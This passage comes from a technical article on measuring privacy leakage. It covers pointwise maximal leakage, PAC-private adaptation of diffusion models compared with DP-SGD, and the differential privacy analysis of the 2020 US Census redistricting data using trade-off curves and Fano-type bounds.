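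They deliberately accept one limitation in their threat model, which assumes that the designer can tolerate a random event that reveals everything, as long as it is very unlikely. For the HIV result, maximal leakage is 0.01 nats, the same as min-entropy leakage.

### Leakage for each output

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) considers this tolerance inadequate for some uses, such as healthcare, and measures each output separately. The pointwise maximal leakage of an output y is

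ℓ(y) = ln max_x [Pr(x | y) / Pr(x)]

The leakage ℓ of an output y is the log of the largest factor by which y raises the probability of any value of the secret. A blank page from the printing mechanism has a leakage of 0, and a printed number has a leakage of 23.0 nats. Averaging e^ℓ over the outputs and taking the log gives the maximal leakage, 18.4 nats.

| For a random ten-digit number | Prints the number 1% of the time | Lists half of all numbers | Any mechanism with ε = 0.69 |
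|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.23 | 0.23 | at most 0.06 |
| Min-entropy leakage (nats) | 18.4 | 0.50 | at most 0.69 |
| Maximal leakage (nats) | 18.4 | 0.50 | at most 0.69 |
| Largest pointwise leakage (nats) | 23.0 | 0.50 | at most 0.69 |
| Success | 1% | 1.7 in 10^10 | at most 2 in 10^10 |

Mutual information is the only measure in the table that does not distinguish the first two mechanisms. For the HIV result, min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage would also be small, and only the pointwise measure would show that a printed result removes all doubt. It would equal ln 2, the maximum for a secret with two equally likely values.

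*Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) and *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) use the pointwise measure for the same reason, that an average can seriously understate the risk when revealing outputs are rare. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) treats the pointwise measure as a generalisation of local differential privacy, in which people randomise their own data before sending it. According to Saeidian and colleagues, a mechanism satisfies ε-DP exactly when the pointwise leakage about every record is at most ε under all priors that make the records independent.

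If the analyst fixes one prior instead, the pointwise limit is weaker than ε-DP and allows more useful mechanisms. Suppose a patient's blood group has four equally likely values, and a release rules out one of them without distinguishing among the other three. Their probabilities rise from 1/4 to 1/3, a leakage of 0.29 nats. This release violates ε-DP for every finite ε, because its output is impossible under one of the four values. Song and Oechtering (2026), in *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, use this freedom in mechanisms that give the least useful outputs zero probability while still meeting a strict limit on pointwise leakage.

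A strict limit on every output would rule out the printing mechanism. An organisation willing to tolerate rare failures might instead cap at δ the probability that leakage exceeds some threshold. Unlike the δ of approximate differential privacy, this one would be a true failure probability. But Saeidian and colleagues show that merging some of the outputs can break this guarantee. In their example with four equally likely secrets, 10% of releases identify the secret, and the others raise no value's probability by more than a factor of 10/9. After each revealing output is merged with a common one, every release raises some value's probability by a factor of 6/5. Merging raises the chance of exceeding 10/9 from 10% to 100%, even though the merged release contains less information.

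The *PML envelope* is the smallest threshold that the leakage exceeds with probability at most δ, even after any further processing of the output. Suppose the organisation using the printing mechanism tolerates a failure probability of 5%. The raw outputs meet a threshold of 0 nats, because 99% of the pages are blank. If someone then replaces about 4% of the blank pages with random account numbers, a number appears on 5% of the pages, and each one is correct with probability 20%, which is a leakage of 21.4 nats. The envelope at δ = 5% is therefore 21.4 nats.

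## Image generators with a cap on mutual information

Owners of private images sometimes want to publish an image generator trained on them, or artificial images from it, in place of the originals. Most current generators are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. They can memorise individual training images and so may expose the originals.

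The earlier training examples convert a noise level or a privacy parameter into nats. In *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose a cap β on the mutual information between the private images and the release, then calculate how much noise will meet it.

### What PAC privacy promises

In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) proposed the framework behind this method. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which in learning theory describes a learner that usually gets close to the right answer. Xiao and Devadas study when an adversary cannot do this.

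PAC privacy extends the guessing game to a whole private dataset X, drawn from a distribution that the adversary knows. A rule fixed in advance determines whether the adversary's estimate counts as a success. It could require one person's exact record, a face that looks close enough, or a correct answer about whether someone was in the data. PAC privacy limits how much better the adversary's best guess can be after the release than before it.

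Their main theorem applies the baseline form of Fano's inequality, with success s and baseline p*, to the whole dataset:

kl(s‖p*) ≤ I(X; release)

One cap on the right-hand side covers every possible rule, and only the baseline changes from rule to rule. Solving for s gives these limits on success:

| Cap β (nats) | Baseline 50% | Baseline 10% | Baseline 1% | Baseline 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
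| 0.01 | 57.1% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.13 | 74.9% | 28.2% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 49.5% | 22.2% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 68.9% | 35.7% | 15.5% |
| 2.7 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 37% |

Xiao and Devadas use a 1% baseline and 1 nat as an example. The cap rules out nothing once β reaches ln(1/p*), which is only 0.69 nats for a secret with even odds.

The limits are lower for a single record if the records are independent, because the information about the separate records then adds up to at most β. Suppose a mechanism treats 50 independent records alike and leaks at most 1 nat in total. It leaks at most 0.02 nats about each record, so a 1% baseline can rise only to 3.6%. (Xiao and Devadas get 6% by a different argument.)

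This division only works against an adversary who doesn't know the other records. Someone who knows only the sum of 50 incomes can infer little about any one of them, but someone who also knows 49 of the incomes can calculate the last. An adversary who knows all the other records can learn up to the full β about the remaining one, on average over datasets from the distribution.

### Retraining to find the noise

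Miao and colleagues keep the weights of a public diffusion model fixed and use the private images only to train an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers. One kind, Textual Inversion, learns 768 numbers that represent a made-up word for the new subject. The other, LoRA, learns pairs of small matrices and adds their products to some of the model's weights.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a resample of the private images, of the same size as the original set and with replacement, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
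2. Train an adapter on the resample. Repeat both steps until one more run changes the total variance of the adapters by less than 5%, which took 96 runs.
3. Compute the covariance of the 96 adapters. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the adapters vary without correlation, and its eigenvalues λ_i are the variances in those directions.
4. Train once on the private images, add Gaussian noise once, and publish the result.

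The noise variance in direction i is

e_i = √λ_i · Σ_j √λ_j / (2β)

To see why this keeps the mutual information below β, write φ for the trained adapter and B for the noise.

1. The release depends on the images only through φ, so I(X; φ + B) ≤ I(φ; φ + B).
2. The right-hand side is the entropy of φ + B minus the entropy of B. Among all distributions with the same covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The variance of φ + B in direction i is λ_i + e_i, so the mutual information is at most ½ Σ ln(1 + λ_i/e_i).
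3. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, this is at most ½ Σ λ_i/e_i.
4. The noise rule makes λ_i/e_i equal to 2β·√λ_i / Σ_j √λ_j. These terms add up to 2β, and half of that is β.

The cap also covers any images that someone makes with the published adapter, because further processing cannot add information about X.

Other choices of e_i would also satisfy step 3, but this one needs the least total noise. Suppose the adapters vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in 99 others. Equal noise in all directions would need about 25 times as much total variance. Xiao and Devadas report a similar saving for the average of about 30,000 small photographs chosen at random from 60,000. Noise with a typical length of 0.28 kept the mutual information below 1 nat, while a worst-case analysis required a length of 17.7. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) applied the approach to standard methods such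 as clustering and random forests. Miao and colleagues follow their proof.

LoRA needs an extra step because two adapters with different matrices can behave identically. For example, doubling one matrix in a pair and halving the other leaves their product unchanged. Miao and colleagues rewrite each pair in a standard form before measuring the covariance, so that the noise doesn't have to cover these differences.

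### Dogs, faces and blood cells

The experiments compare this method with DP-SGD, which adds noise at every training step. Both methods used the same pretrained models, adapters and training schedules.

In the personalisation tests, the generator had to learn one subject from a few photographs. Miao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 3 to 15 photographs per subject from DreamBooth and CustomConcept101, two collections of objects and pets. They used Textual Inversion with 12 photographs each for 50 people in the CelebA-HQ face collection. They then scored how closely the generated images resembled the real ones.

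The full-dataset tests used adapters trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), satellite images (EuroSAT) and pictures of blood cells (BloodMNIST) to generate thousands of artificial images. A classifier trained only on these artificial images then labeled real ones.

In each cell below, the PAC method comes first and DP-SGD second:

| Epsilon (DP-SGD) | β (PAC), nats | Likeness, DreamBooth | Likeness, faces | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, blood cells |
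|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.232 / 0.140 | 0.037 / 0.002 | 36.4% / 35.7% | 12.7% / 12.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.352 / 0.149 | 0.103 / 0.002 | 43.1% / 37.2% | 26.4% / 14.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.379 / 0.179 | 0.195 / 0.004 | 52.6% / 39.9% | 30.2% / 14.8% |

The PAC method preserved likeness much better than DP-SGD at every setting. With DP-SGD, the generated faces looked almost nothing like the person. At ε = 3, however, the PAC method's images of objects matched the text prompts less well than DP-SGD's.

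The classifier results at ε = 3 show no real difference between the methods. The confidence intervals are several points wide, and random guessing among the eight blood cell types would be right 12.5% of the time. The PAC method leads only at larger budgets. At ε = 10 it led by 12 points for blood cells, 6 for clothing and 4 for satellite images, though the intervals for clothing still overlap.

### Is the comparison fair?

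To compare the methods, Miao and colleagues need a β that corresponds to each epsilon. They use a bound from Kulynych and colleagues that limits success under (ε, δ)-DP for any baseline, and apply it at a baseline of 1/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 3 this baseline is 4.7%, and the bound lets it rise to 95.3%. They set β to the divergence between these two probabilities. For small δ it simplifies to

β = ε·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

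which is also the formula that Cuff and Yu give for the largest divergence under ε-DP. It is 2.7 nats at ε = 3 and practically equal to ε from 10 upwards.

The comparison uses the baseline at which the differential privacy bound allows the largest divergence, which gives the PAC method the largest possible budget. At every other baseline, DP-SGD has the stronger guarantee. With ε = 3 and a baseline of 1%, DP-SGD limits the adversary's success rate to 20%, while a budget of 2.7 nats allows 72%. With a baseline of 0.01%, the limits are 0.2% and 37%.

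*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) instead matches the two guarantees at a baseline of 50%. An epsilon of 1 then corresponds to 0.11 nats, compared with 0.46 under the formula above. Miao and colleagues' strictest setting, 2.7 nats, corresponds to no finite epsilon on this scale, because any cap above 0.69 nats allows the adversary to succeed 100% of the time.

The (ε, δ) pair also understates DP-SGD's protection. For a subject with four photographs, every training step uses all four, and the whole run is equivalent to a single release with Gaussian noise. At ε = 3 and δ = 10^−5, an exact calculation for Gaussian noise shows that a 4.7% baseline for one photograph can rise only to 17%, not to the 95% that the pair alone allows. If the four photographs are independent, the PAC method's 2.7 nats leave 0.68 nats for each, which still allows a rise to 44%. To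 limit the rise to 17%, a cap on one photograph's leakage would have to be 0.10 nats.

For large datasets, the comparison can be unfair to the PAC method. If the satellite collection's 21,600 training images are independent, a cap of 10 nats allows an average of 0.0005 nats per image. A guess about a typical image that would be right half the time by chance then succeeds at most 51.5% of the time. The guarantee with ε = 10 limits the same guess only to 99.998%, but that limit also holds for unusual images and for an adversary who knows all the other images.

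DP-SGD may also have been at a disadvantage because it used the same training schedule as the PAC method, with batches of only four or eight images in the LoRA tests. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger scale and careful tuning improved DP-SGD's results.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

PAC privacy assumes that the private data come from a distribution the adversary knows. In the personalisation tests, every resample of a dog's photographs shows the same dog, so the noise is only large enough to hide which photographs the owner used. The dog's appearance is part of the distribution, so the guarantee doesn't protect it. A high likeness score therefore doesn't count as a leak, even when the subject is a person and the published adapter lets anyone generate their face.

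If the distribution covered faces in general, the adapters would vary far more between datasets, so the rule would add far more noise and much of the likeness would disappear. Someone who wants to hide their appearance needs this version of the guarantee, which Miao and colleagues did not test.

The cap also applies to an average over datasets, so some datasets can leak much more than the average, as with the mechanism that publishes the secret one time in a hundred. An unusual photograph may move the adapter much further than a typical one, and noise fitted to typical variation may not hide that photograph's effect.

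A more serious problem is that the theorem uses the true covariance of the adapters, while the procedure estimates it from 96 training runs. After subtracting their mean, 96 adapters can vary in at most 95 directions. A Textual Inversion adapter has 768 numbers, so in at least 673 directions the estimated variance is exactly zero and the noise rule, as written, adds no noise. If the final adapter differs from the others in any of these directions, the release reveals the difference exactly, and the proof no longer gives a finite cap. The 5% stopping test cannot detect this because it checks only the total variance. LoRA adapters have many more numbers, so even more directions get no noise.

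Xiao and Devadas's algorithm adds a safety term to each estimated variance to allow for errors in the estimate, which puts some noise in every direction. The algorithm then guarantees the cap with a chosen level of confidence, if there are enough training runs for the number of dimensions. Miao and colleagues omit the safety term.

Four photographs allow only 35 different resamples, which may be a poor guide to how adapters would vary with other photographs of the same subject. Resampling also makes the shape of the noise depend on the private photographs, whereas the theorem assumes the noise is independent of them. An adversary who knows the noise distribution, as PAC privacy assumes, might learn something about the photographs from its shape alone.

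### Making the distribution real

Critics object to the distributional assumption itself. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* calls such assumptions especially tempting because ordinary statistical analysis often relies on them.

Xiao and Devadas (2025), in *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization*, answer that the data owner can create the distribution by picking a random subset from a pool of records and training only on that. The secret is then which subset the owner picked, and its distribution is known exactly. They also argue that a wrong or incomplete prior can't help the adversary. In their 2022 paper, they concede that PAC privacy doesn't apply where the owner can neither simulate nor access the process that generates the data.

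Zhu and colleagues apply the subsampling idea by drawing 128 subsets of the training data, with every record in exactly half of them, and training a model on each. They pick one subset at random as the secret, and the model trained on it answers users' queries with added noise. The owner can compute all 128 possible answers, so the covariance is exact rather than estimated. A variance of zero therefore means that all the models agree, so the answer reveals nothing about the subset and needs no noise.

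A prediction service also has to deal with users who choose each query based on earlier answers. Suppose those answers have narrowed the secret down to two subsets, and a user asks a question to which the model for one of those subsets would answer 1 and the other 127 models would answer 0. The variance of the answer is only 0.008 under the original prior but 0.25 under the user's current beliefs, so noise based on the prior has about 1/32 of the variance it needs.

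Earlier results for this situation either let the total cap grow with the square of the number of queries or required worst-case noise. In Zhu and colleagues' method, the owner uses Bayes' rule to track what a perfect adversary would believe after each answer, and fits the noise to those beliefs. They prove that the total cap is then the sum of the caps for the separate queries. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) uses this result for database queries, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies PAC privacy to generating text. Miao and colleagues publish only one adapter, so they don't need the result, but an owner who later published a second adapter from the same photographs would have to account for both.

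On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhu and colleagues allowed 2^−32 nats per query. A million queries then leak at most 0.00023 nats in total, which limits membership inference to 51.1%. The service labelled 87.8% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% without noise. With a looser limit of 2^−12 nats per query, their attack identified members 74% of the time after 100,000 queries and every time after 600,000. At 2^−20 nats, it reached only 52.5% after a million queries, although the bound no longer excluded any success rate. The attack used randomly chosen queries, so choosing them more carefully might improve its success rate.

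This method has its own drawbacks. The chosen model is trained on only half the data, each query runs 128 models, and the owner can track beliefs exactly only when the list of possible subsets is short. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, because it doesn't depend on the input distribution.

### Reducing wasted noise

The Gaussian step in the noise proof can also leave much of the budget unused. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, prove that the bound is exact only if the noisy output is Gaussian. If the secret has only a few possible values, the bound rises far above the secret's entropy as the noise shrinks, as the general theorem's cap did for the warfarin model. They also show that a mechanism with a larger nominal budget can even leak less, so two mechanisms with the same β may protect their data very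 differently.

One remedy keeps the Gaussian noise, estimates how far the output is from Gaussian, and subtracts a cautious version of that estimate from the reported leak. The owner can then use the saved nats for later releases.

The other remedy chooses the noise through a game between two programs. One looks for the smallest noise that leaves enough uncertainty about the data, while the other, the decoder, learns to recover the data from the noisy output. In the reported experiments, this gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than both the original PAC method and differential privacy.

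With a perfect decoder, the game would find the best noise and use the budget exactly. In practice, the decoder is a trained model and may miss patterns that a better adversary would find. The remaining uncertainty then looks larger than it is, and the program adds too little noise. If the covariance is right, the Gaussian bound errs only towards too much noise, whereas the game's guarantee also depends on how good the decoder is.

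## The 2020 United States Census release

PAC privacy protects typical datasets from a known distribution. A census also has to protect unusual people, and anyone can attack its published tables. For 2020, the US Census Bureau had the records of 331,449,281 people and had to publish figures that states use to draw electoral districts. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the Bureau protected those records with differential privacy, which doesn't depend on hiding the method. The new system replaced record swapping, which the Bureau had used from 1990 to 2010. Kifer and colleagues, some of whom worked on the new system, point out that the Bureau kept the swap rate secret, so outside statisticians couldn't correct for the effects of swapping.

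The TopDown Algorithm first counts people in many categories at every geographic level, from the nation down to the census block, and adds random noise to each count. It then turns the noisy counts into a consistent set of artificial individual records, which the published tables summarise. This second step can't undo the protection, because further processing of the noisy counts reveals nothing new about the people counted.

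One of Kifer and colleagues' examples is a query that counts Fairfax County residents in 126 groups, defined by 63 combinations of races and by whether residents are 18 or over. The noise added to each count is a whole-number version of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 7.6. Changing one resident's race lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two possible sets of true counts is √2.

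The Bureau tracks the leak with a parameter ρ (rho). A mechanism satisfies *zero-concentrated differential privacy* with parameter ρ if the Rényi divergence of every order α between its output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most ρα. At order 1, this caps the mutual information at ρ nats. The Fairfax query has ρ = 0.0175. The values for separate queries add up, and the whole redistricting file, published in August 2021, has ρ = 2.63.

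Kulynych and colleagues analyse the state-level data alone, which satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10^−10. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

and ρ = 1 gives exactly this pair. The calculations below therefore use ρ = 1, which also reproduces the paper's worst-case figures.

PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* lists counts published without noise, which include the total population of each state and the number of housing units in each block. A strong adversary who knows everyone else's record can subtract the state's other residents from its exact total and learn whether the target lives there. The guarantee can therefore protect someone's race or age against this adversary, but not their state of residence.

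### From 99 points to 52

Kulynych and colleagues ask how much the state-level data could raise an adversary's success above the baseline, for whichever baseline makes the percentage-point gain largest. The standard formula for an (ε, δ) pair allows more than 99 points, an analysis based on Rényi DP allows 73, and their own bound allows 52. The noise is the same in all three cases. Fano's inequality in its baseline form, with a cap of 1 nat, falls between the last two:

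| Analysis | Baseline with the largest gain | Bound on success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair (10.6, 10^−10) | 0.0025% | 99.998% | over 99 |
| Rényi DP at every order | 20% | 93% | 73 |
| Fano, baseline form | 25% | 91% | 66 |
| Trade-off curve | 24% | 76% | 52 |

The first row is so high because a bound based on a single (ε, δ) pair has to hold for every mechanism that satisfies that pair, including one that uses its whole budget to reveal one person's answer. The Bureau's noise also satisfies many other pairs, including (0, 0.52), which directly limits the gain to 52 points.

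These figures cover only the state-level data. For the whole redistricting file, ρ = 2.63, and the method in the last row bounds the adversary's gain at 75 points.

### Reconstruction robustness

The 73-point figure comes from the work of Balle, Cherubin and Hayes. They call a mechanism (r, s)-*reconstruction robust* if, for a given prior, the adversary's reconstruction of the record has an error of at most r with probability at most s. The analyst chooses how to measure error, such as by the number of wrong pixels or the distance between two ages. If only an exact match counts, s limits the adversary's probability of success in the guessing game, as Guo and colleagues note. The baseline b is the probability that the best fixed guess, made without the release, has an error of at most r.

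Their Rényi bound has a short proof. Let P_x be the distribution of the release when the secret is x, and let Q be its distribution when a fixed record replaces the target's. Let A_x be the set of releases that lead the adversary to a close enough guess of x.

1. If the Rényi divergence of order α between P_x and Q is at most γ, Hölder's inequality gives P_x(A_x) ≤ (e^γ·Q(A_x))^((α−1)/α).
2. Success is the average of P_x(A_x) over the prior. The exponent is below 1, so the average of the powers is at most the power of the average.
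3. The average of Q(A_x) is the success rate of an adversary whose release has nothing to do with the secret. It can't exceed b.

Hence success ≤ (e^γ·b)^((α−1)/α). With γ = ρα, the best order is √(ln(1/b)/ρ), and the bound becomes

success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/b) − √ρ)²)

as long as b is below e^−ρ. This is the formula from the credit card example, with the baseline in place of 1/M. At a baseline of 20% and ρ = 1 it allows 93%. Above 37% it rules out nothing.

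### Trade-off curves

Suppose an adversary wants to know whether the census data contain the target's real record or a particular substitute. Any decision rule can raise a false alarm when the data contain the substitute, or miss the real record when they contain it. A *trade-off curve* f gives the lowest possible miss rate f(a) for each false-alarm rate a. A mechanism satisfies *f-DP* if no test between neighbouring datasets with false-alarm rate a can have a miss rate below f(a).

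For Gaussian noise, the exact curve is known. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and μ for the distance between the two noiseless outputs in standard deviations, which here is √(2ρ). The highest detection rate at false-alarm rate a is

1 − f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ)

With ρ = 1, an adversary who accepts false alarms 10% of the time can detect the real record at most 55% of the time.

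The census adds whole-number noise to millions of counts, and no formula exists for the resulting curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. Kifer and colleagues simulated the curve for the redistricting file, with a million draws from each of two neighbouring datasets. At false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the best test detected the change 49%, 74% and 84% of the time. These rates match the Gaussian formula to two decimal places. A limit derived from ρ alone, ignoring the shape of the noise, would have allowed detection rates of 70%, 95% and 96%.

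Kulynych and colleagues turn the curve into a limit on guessing:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The proof follows the Rényi argument, with a different first step.

1. Treat "the adversary names x" as a test that tries to tell P_x from Q. Its false-alarm rate is Q(A_x), so its detection rate P_x(A_x) is at most 1 − f(Q(A_x)).
2. Trade-off curves are convex, so 1 − f is concave. By Jensen's inequality, averaging over the prior gives success ≤ 1 − f(average of Q(A_x)).
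3. That average is at most the baseline, and 1 − f never falls as its argument rises. Hence success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The proof does not require an exact match, so the same formula covers attribute inference, approximate reconstruction and *singling out*, which means finding a description that fits only the target's record.

Anyone who doesn't want to choose a baseline can maximise the gain over all of them:

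success − baseline ≤ η, where η is the largest value of 1 − f(a) − a

This η is the *total variation distance*, the most that the probability of any event can differ between two neighbouring datasets. It is also the value of δ at ε = 0, so ordinary privacy software can compute it. For Gaussian noise, η = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is 0.52 at ρ = 1.

Again, a single number doesn't show how the leak is distributed. The mechanism that prints an account number one time in a hundred has an η of only 0.01, but its full trade-off curve shows that the adversary can detect the number 1% of the time with no false alarms.

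### Using less noise

A more accurate privacy analysis lets an organisation publish better data at the same risk. The Bureau had asked whether the 2020 census was more private than its published guarantees. Su, Su and Wang (2024) answer in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* that it was, at all eight geographic levels. They use trade-off curves to track the combined effect of the queries, and find that the Bureau could have cut the noise variance by 15% to 25% with nearly the same protection.

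In the state-level figures, the slack comes from the conversion formula, which gives ε = 10.6 for ρ = 1 at δ = 10^−10, while the exact Gaussian curve gives 9.6. Reducing the noise variance by about 16% would raise the exact ε to 10.6.

Kulynych and colleagues find similar improvements in other experiments. In one, they trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences and limited the worst-case gain to 15 points. Switching from the Rényi analysis to the trade-off curve allowed less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. In another, a database answered statistical queries with Laplace noise. With a 10% baseline and a maximum gain of 20 points, their analysis allowed 15 queries, compared with five under the standard one.

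### When Fano's inequality gives the lower bound

The general trade-off bound is never worse than the baseline form of Fano's inequality if the analyst's cap on mutual information is the largest divergence between two neighbouring datasets. A test's false-alarm rate a and detection rate d must satisfy kl(d‖a) ≤ D(P_x‖Q), by the data-processing inequality. The curve therefore already respects the limit that Fano's inequality would impose, and it usually imposes a stricter one. The same reasoning applies to the Rényi bound. At ρ = 1:

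| Baseline | Rényi bound | Fano, cap of 1 nat | Trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 10% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| 1% | 27% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 15.5% | 1.1% |

Fano's inequality is loosest for secrets that are very hard to guess, because limiting the average leakage still allows rare, complete leaks. The Gaussian curve also improves the earlier bound for a random token in GPT-2's training text. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained without the sentence gave a bound of 1.4% at the best Rényi order, and the Gaussian curve gives 0.9% for the same comparison.

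The order of the two bounds can change if the analyst knows the mutual information itself. In the ten-party survey, the app reports the true party with probability 0.55 and each other party with probability 0.05. At a false-alarm rate equal to the baseline, 0.1, the best test for party A against party B always chooses A when the report is A, which uses 0.05 of the false alarms and detects 0.55. Each of the other eight parties is equally likely to be reported whether the true answer is A or B, so the remaining 0.05 of false alarms adds only 0.05 to detection. The trade-off bound is therefore 0.60, while Fano's inequality with the exact mutual information gives 0.55, the true success rate.

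An analyst who knows only that the survey satisfies ε-DP gets a looser upper bound on the adversary's success rate from a trade-off curve than from the odds bound. Here, the curve for a general ε-DP mechanism gives a bound of 0.92, compared with 0.55 from the odds bound.

Choosing a better comparison tightens the 0.60 bound. The proof works for any Q that doesn't depend on the secret, so Q can be an app that reports all ten parties with equal probability. Saying "A" when the report is A then has a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1 and a detection rate of 0.55. The bound becomes 0.55, and the proof no longer needs the mutual information.

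For yes-or-no attributes, Kulynych and colleagues have a specialised bound. If the answer is "yes" with prior probability π, an adversary with false-alarm rate a is right about a fraction 1 − a of the "no" cases and at most 1 − f(a) of the "yes" cases. So

success ≤ the largest value of (1 − π)(1 − a) + π(1 − f(a)) over all a

They compared this with Guo and colleagues' Fano bound for Gaussian noise at three noise levels, using both the formula for the mutual information and an estimate from 10,000 random samples. The specialised bound was lower at every baseline they tested. That was to be expected, since for two candidates at the full distance allowed it equals the success rate of the best possible attack. The following values are for ρ = 1:

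| Bound for a yes-or-no attribute | Baseline 50% | Baseline 90% |
|---|---|---|
| General trade-off bound | 92% | 99.7% |
| Fano, Gaussian formula | 90% | 95.5% |
| Fano, numerical mutual information | 81% | 93% |
| Specialised trade-off bound | 76% | 90.9% |

Here even the formula version of Fano's inequality is tighter than the general trade-off bound. The general proof compares the "yes" and "no" answers only with Q, not with each other, so it allows for them lying on opposite sides of Q, twice as far apart as the guarantee permits.

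For a yes-or-no attribute with a known curve, the specialised bound is the best choice. The general curve suits Gaussian releases about secrets with many values. Fano's inequality is worth the extra work when the mechanism is simple enough to calculate the mutual information and there is no obvious choice of Q. When only a pure epsilon is known, the odds bound is easier and often better.

### A disease that affects one person in 10,000

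Kulynych and colleagues also consider an adversary who uses the state-level data to infer whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. They report a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points. The census doesn't ask about diseases, but the same calculation would apply to a rare combination of races.

The result depends on what the baseline means. If it is 0.01%, the trade-off bound is

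Φ(−3.72 + 1.41) = 1.06%

which is a gain of 1.05 points, over a thousand times the reported figure. A baseline of 0.01% would fit a secret with 10,000 equally likely values. It doesn't fit a guess about whether one named person has the disease, for which the baseline is 99.99%.

At that higher baseline, the general bound allows a gain of just under 0.01 percentage points, still ten times the reported figure. A confusion of units may explain the difference, because the same gain is just under 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The specialised yes-or-no bound limits the gain to about 6 × 10^−12 percentage points, so the claim is true for this baseline, but the general theorem doesn't establish it.

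More importantly, the gain here cannot exceed 0.01 percentage points, whatever the Bureau publishes. Even a list of every patient with the disease would only raise success from 99.99% to 100%. The advantage divides the gain by the room for improvement, so it would be 1 for that list. The general trade-off bound allows an advantage of 0.9986, so by this measure it rules out almost nothing. The specialised bound limits the advantage to less than one in a billion.

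Even that doesn't mean that patients' privacy is intact. A guess changes only when the adversary thinks the disease is more likely than not, and belief can rise a long way from 0.01% before reaching 50%. Suppose the data measured the disease as precisely as the guarantee permits. For someone who has it, the log of the factor by which the release multiplies the adversary's odds follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The belief that this person is ill then rises from 0.01% to:

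| Outcome for a person with the disease | State-level data (ρ = 1) | Whole redistricting file (ρ = 2.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| Exceeded one time in 20 | 0.28% | 5.7% |
| Exceeded one time in 100 | 0.72% | 22% |

With the whole file, the best attack's average gain is still below 0.00001 points. But for one patient in a hundred, the adversary's belief rises from one in 10,000 to more than one in five. An insurer or employer might act on such a suspicion even if it is below 50%.

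The trade-off curve gives a limit on how many people with the disease an adversary could flag at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which is closer to the patient's concern. An adversary who wrongly flags 1% of healthy people can correctly flag at most 18% of patients from the state-level data and 49% from the whole file. In a population of a million with 100 patients, the state-level limit is 18 patients, flagged along with about 10,000 healthy people.

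### Choosing a baseline to get a small number

Kulynych and colleagues consider the choice of baseline a strength of their method because it lets an analyst model a realistic attacker. They distinguish a "marketer", who has no particular target and knows only how common a condition is, from a "journalist", who has looked up the target's background. But they warn that an organisation could make the risk appear smaller than it is by choosing too low a baseline, a form of "privacy theater". They want organisations to be transparent about the choice and to justify it with realistic threats.

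At ρ = 1, an organisation that assumes a baseline of 0.01% can report a gain of about one point. If public information already lets a journalist guess correctly 24% of the time, the bound on the gain from the same release is 52 points. The disease example shows that a very high baseline can also make the gain look small, because the success rate can't rise much further. Publishing the worst-case gain along with the specific one would make it harder to mislead readers by choosing a very low or very high baseline, though it wouldn't reveal large changes in belief about a rare condition.

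### Kifer and colleagues' Bayesian reading

Kifer and colleagues study the adversary's beliefs directly. They use the same comparison as for pure differential privacy, which replaces the target's record with a random one. For a strong adversary, this comparison measures how much the adversary's beliefs change from the prior.

Gaussian noise can't limit the change in an adversary's belief for every output, but it can limit the probability of a large change. If the adversary's prior is correct, the belief in the target's true value rises by a factor of more than e^k with probability at most δ, where the trade-off curve determines k for each δ. For the state-level data, the factor exceeds 45 with probability at most 5% and 109 with probability at most 1%. These limits are higher than the factors in the disease table because they also hold after any further processing of the release. For the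 whole redistricting file, the 5% limit is a factor of about 1,200.

If the adversary is unsure about the other records, the proven limit is weaker:

Pr(factor ≥ e^k) ≤ e^(−(k − ρ)²/4ρ) for k above ρ

For a factor of 45 at ρ = 1, this gives 14% instead of 5%.

Kifer and colleagues concede that the guarantees for the whole file don't look strong. They answer that most people worry about particular facts, and few queries depend on any one of them. For example, someone might not mind revealing which part of a city they live in but want to hide their exact block. The relevant datasets then differ only in the block, and counts for larger areas are the same in both, so those counts add nothing to ρ. The Fairfax query alone (ρ = 0.0175) allows a gain of at most 7.5 points for any baseline. But an adversary interested in someone's race can combine that query with every other table that includes race,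 so the analyst must add up the ρ values of all these queries.

### The 2026 ban on noise

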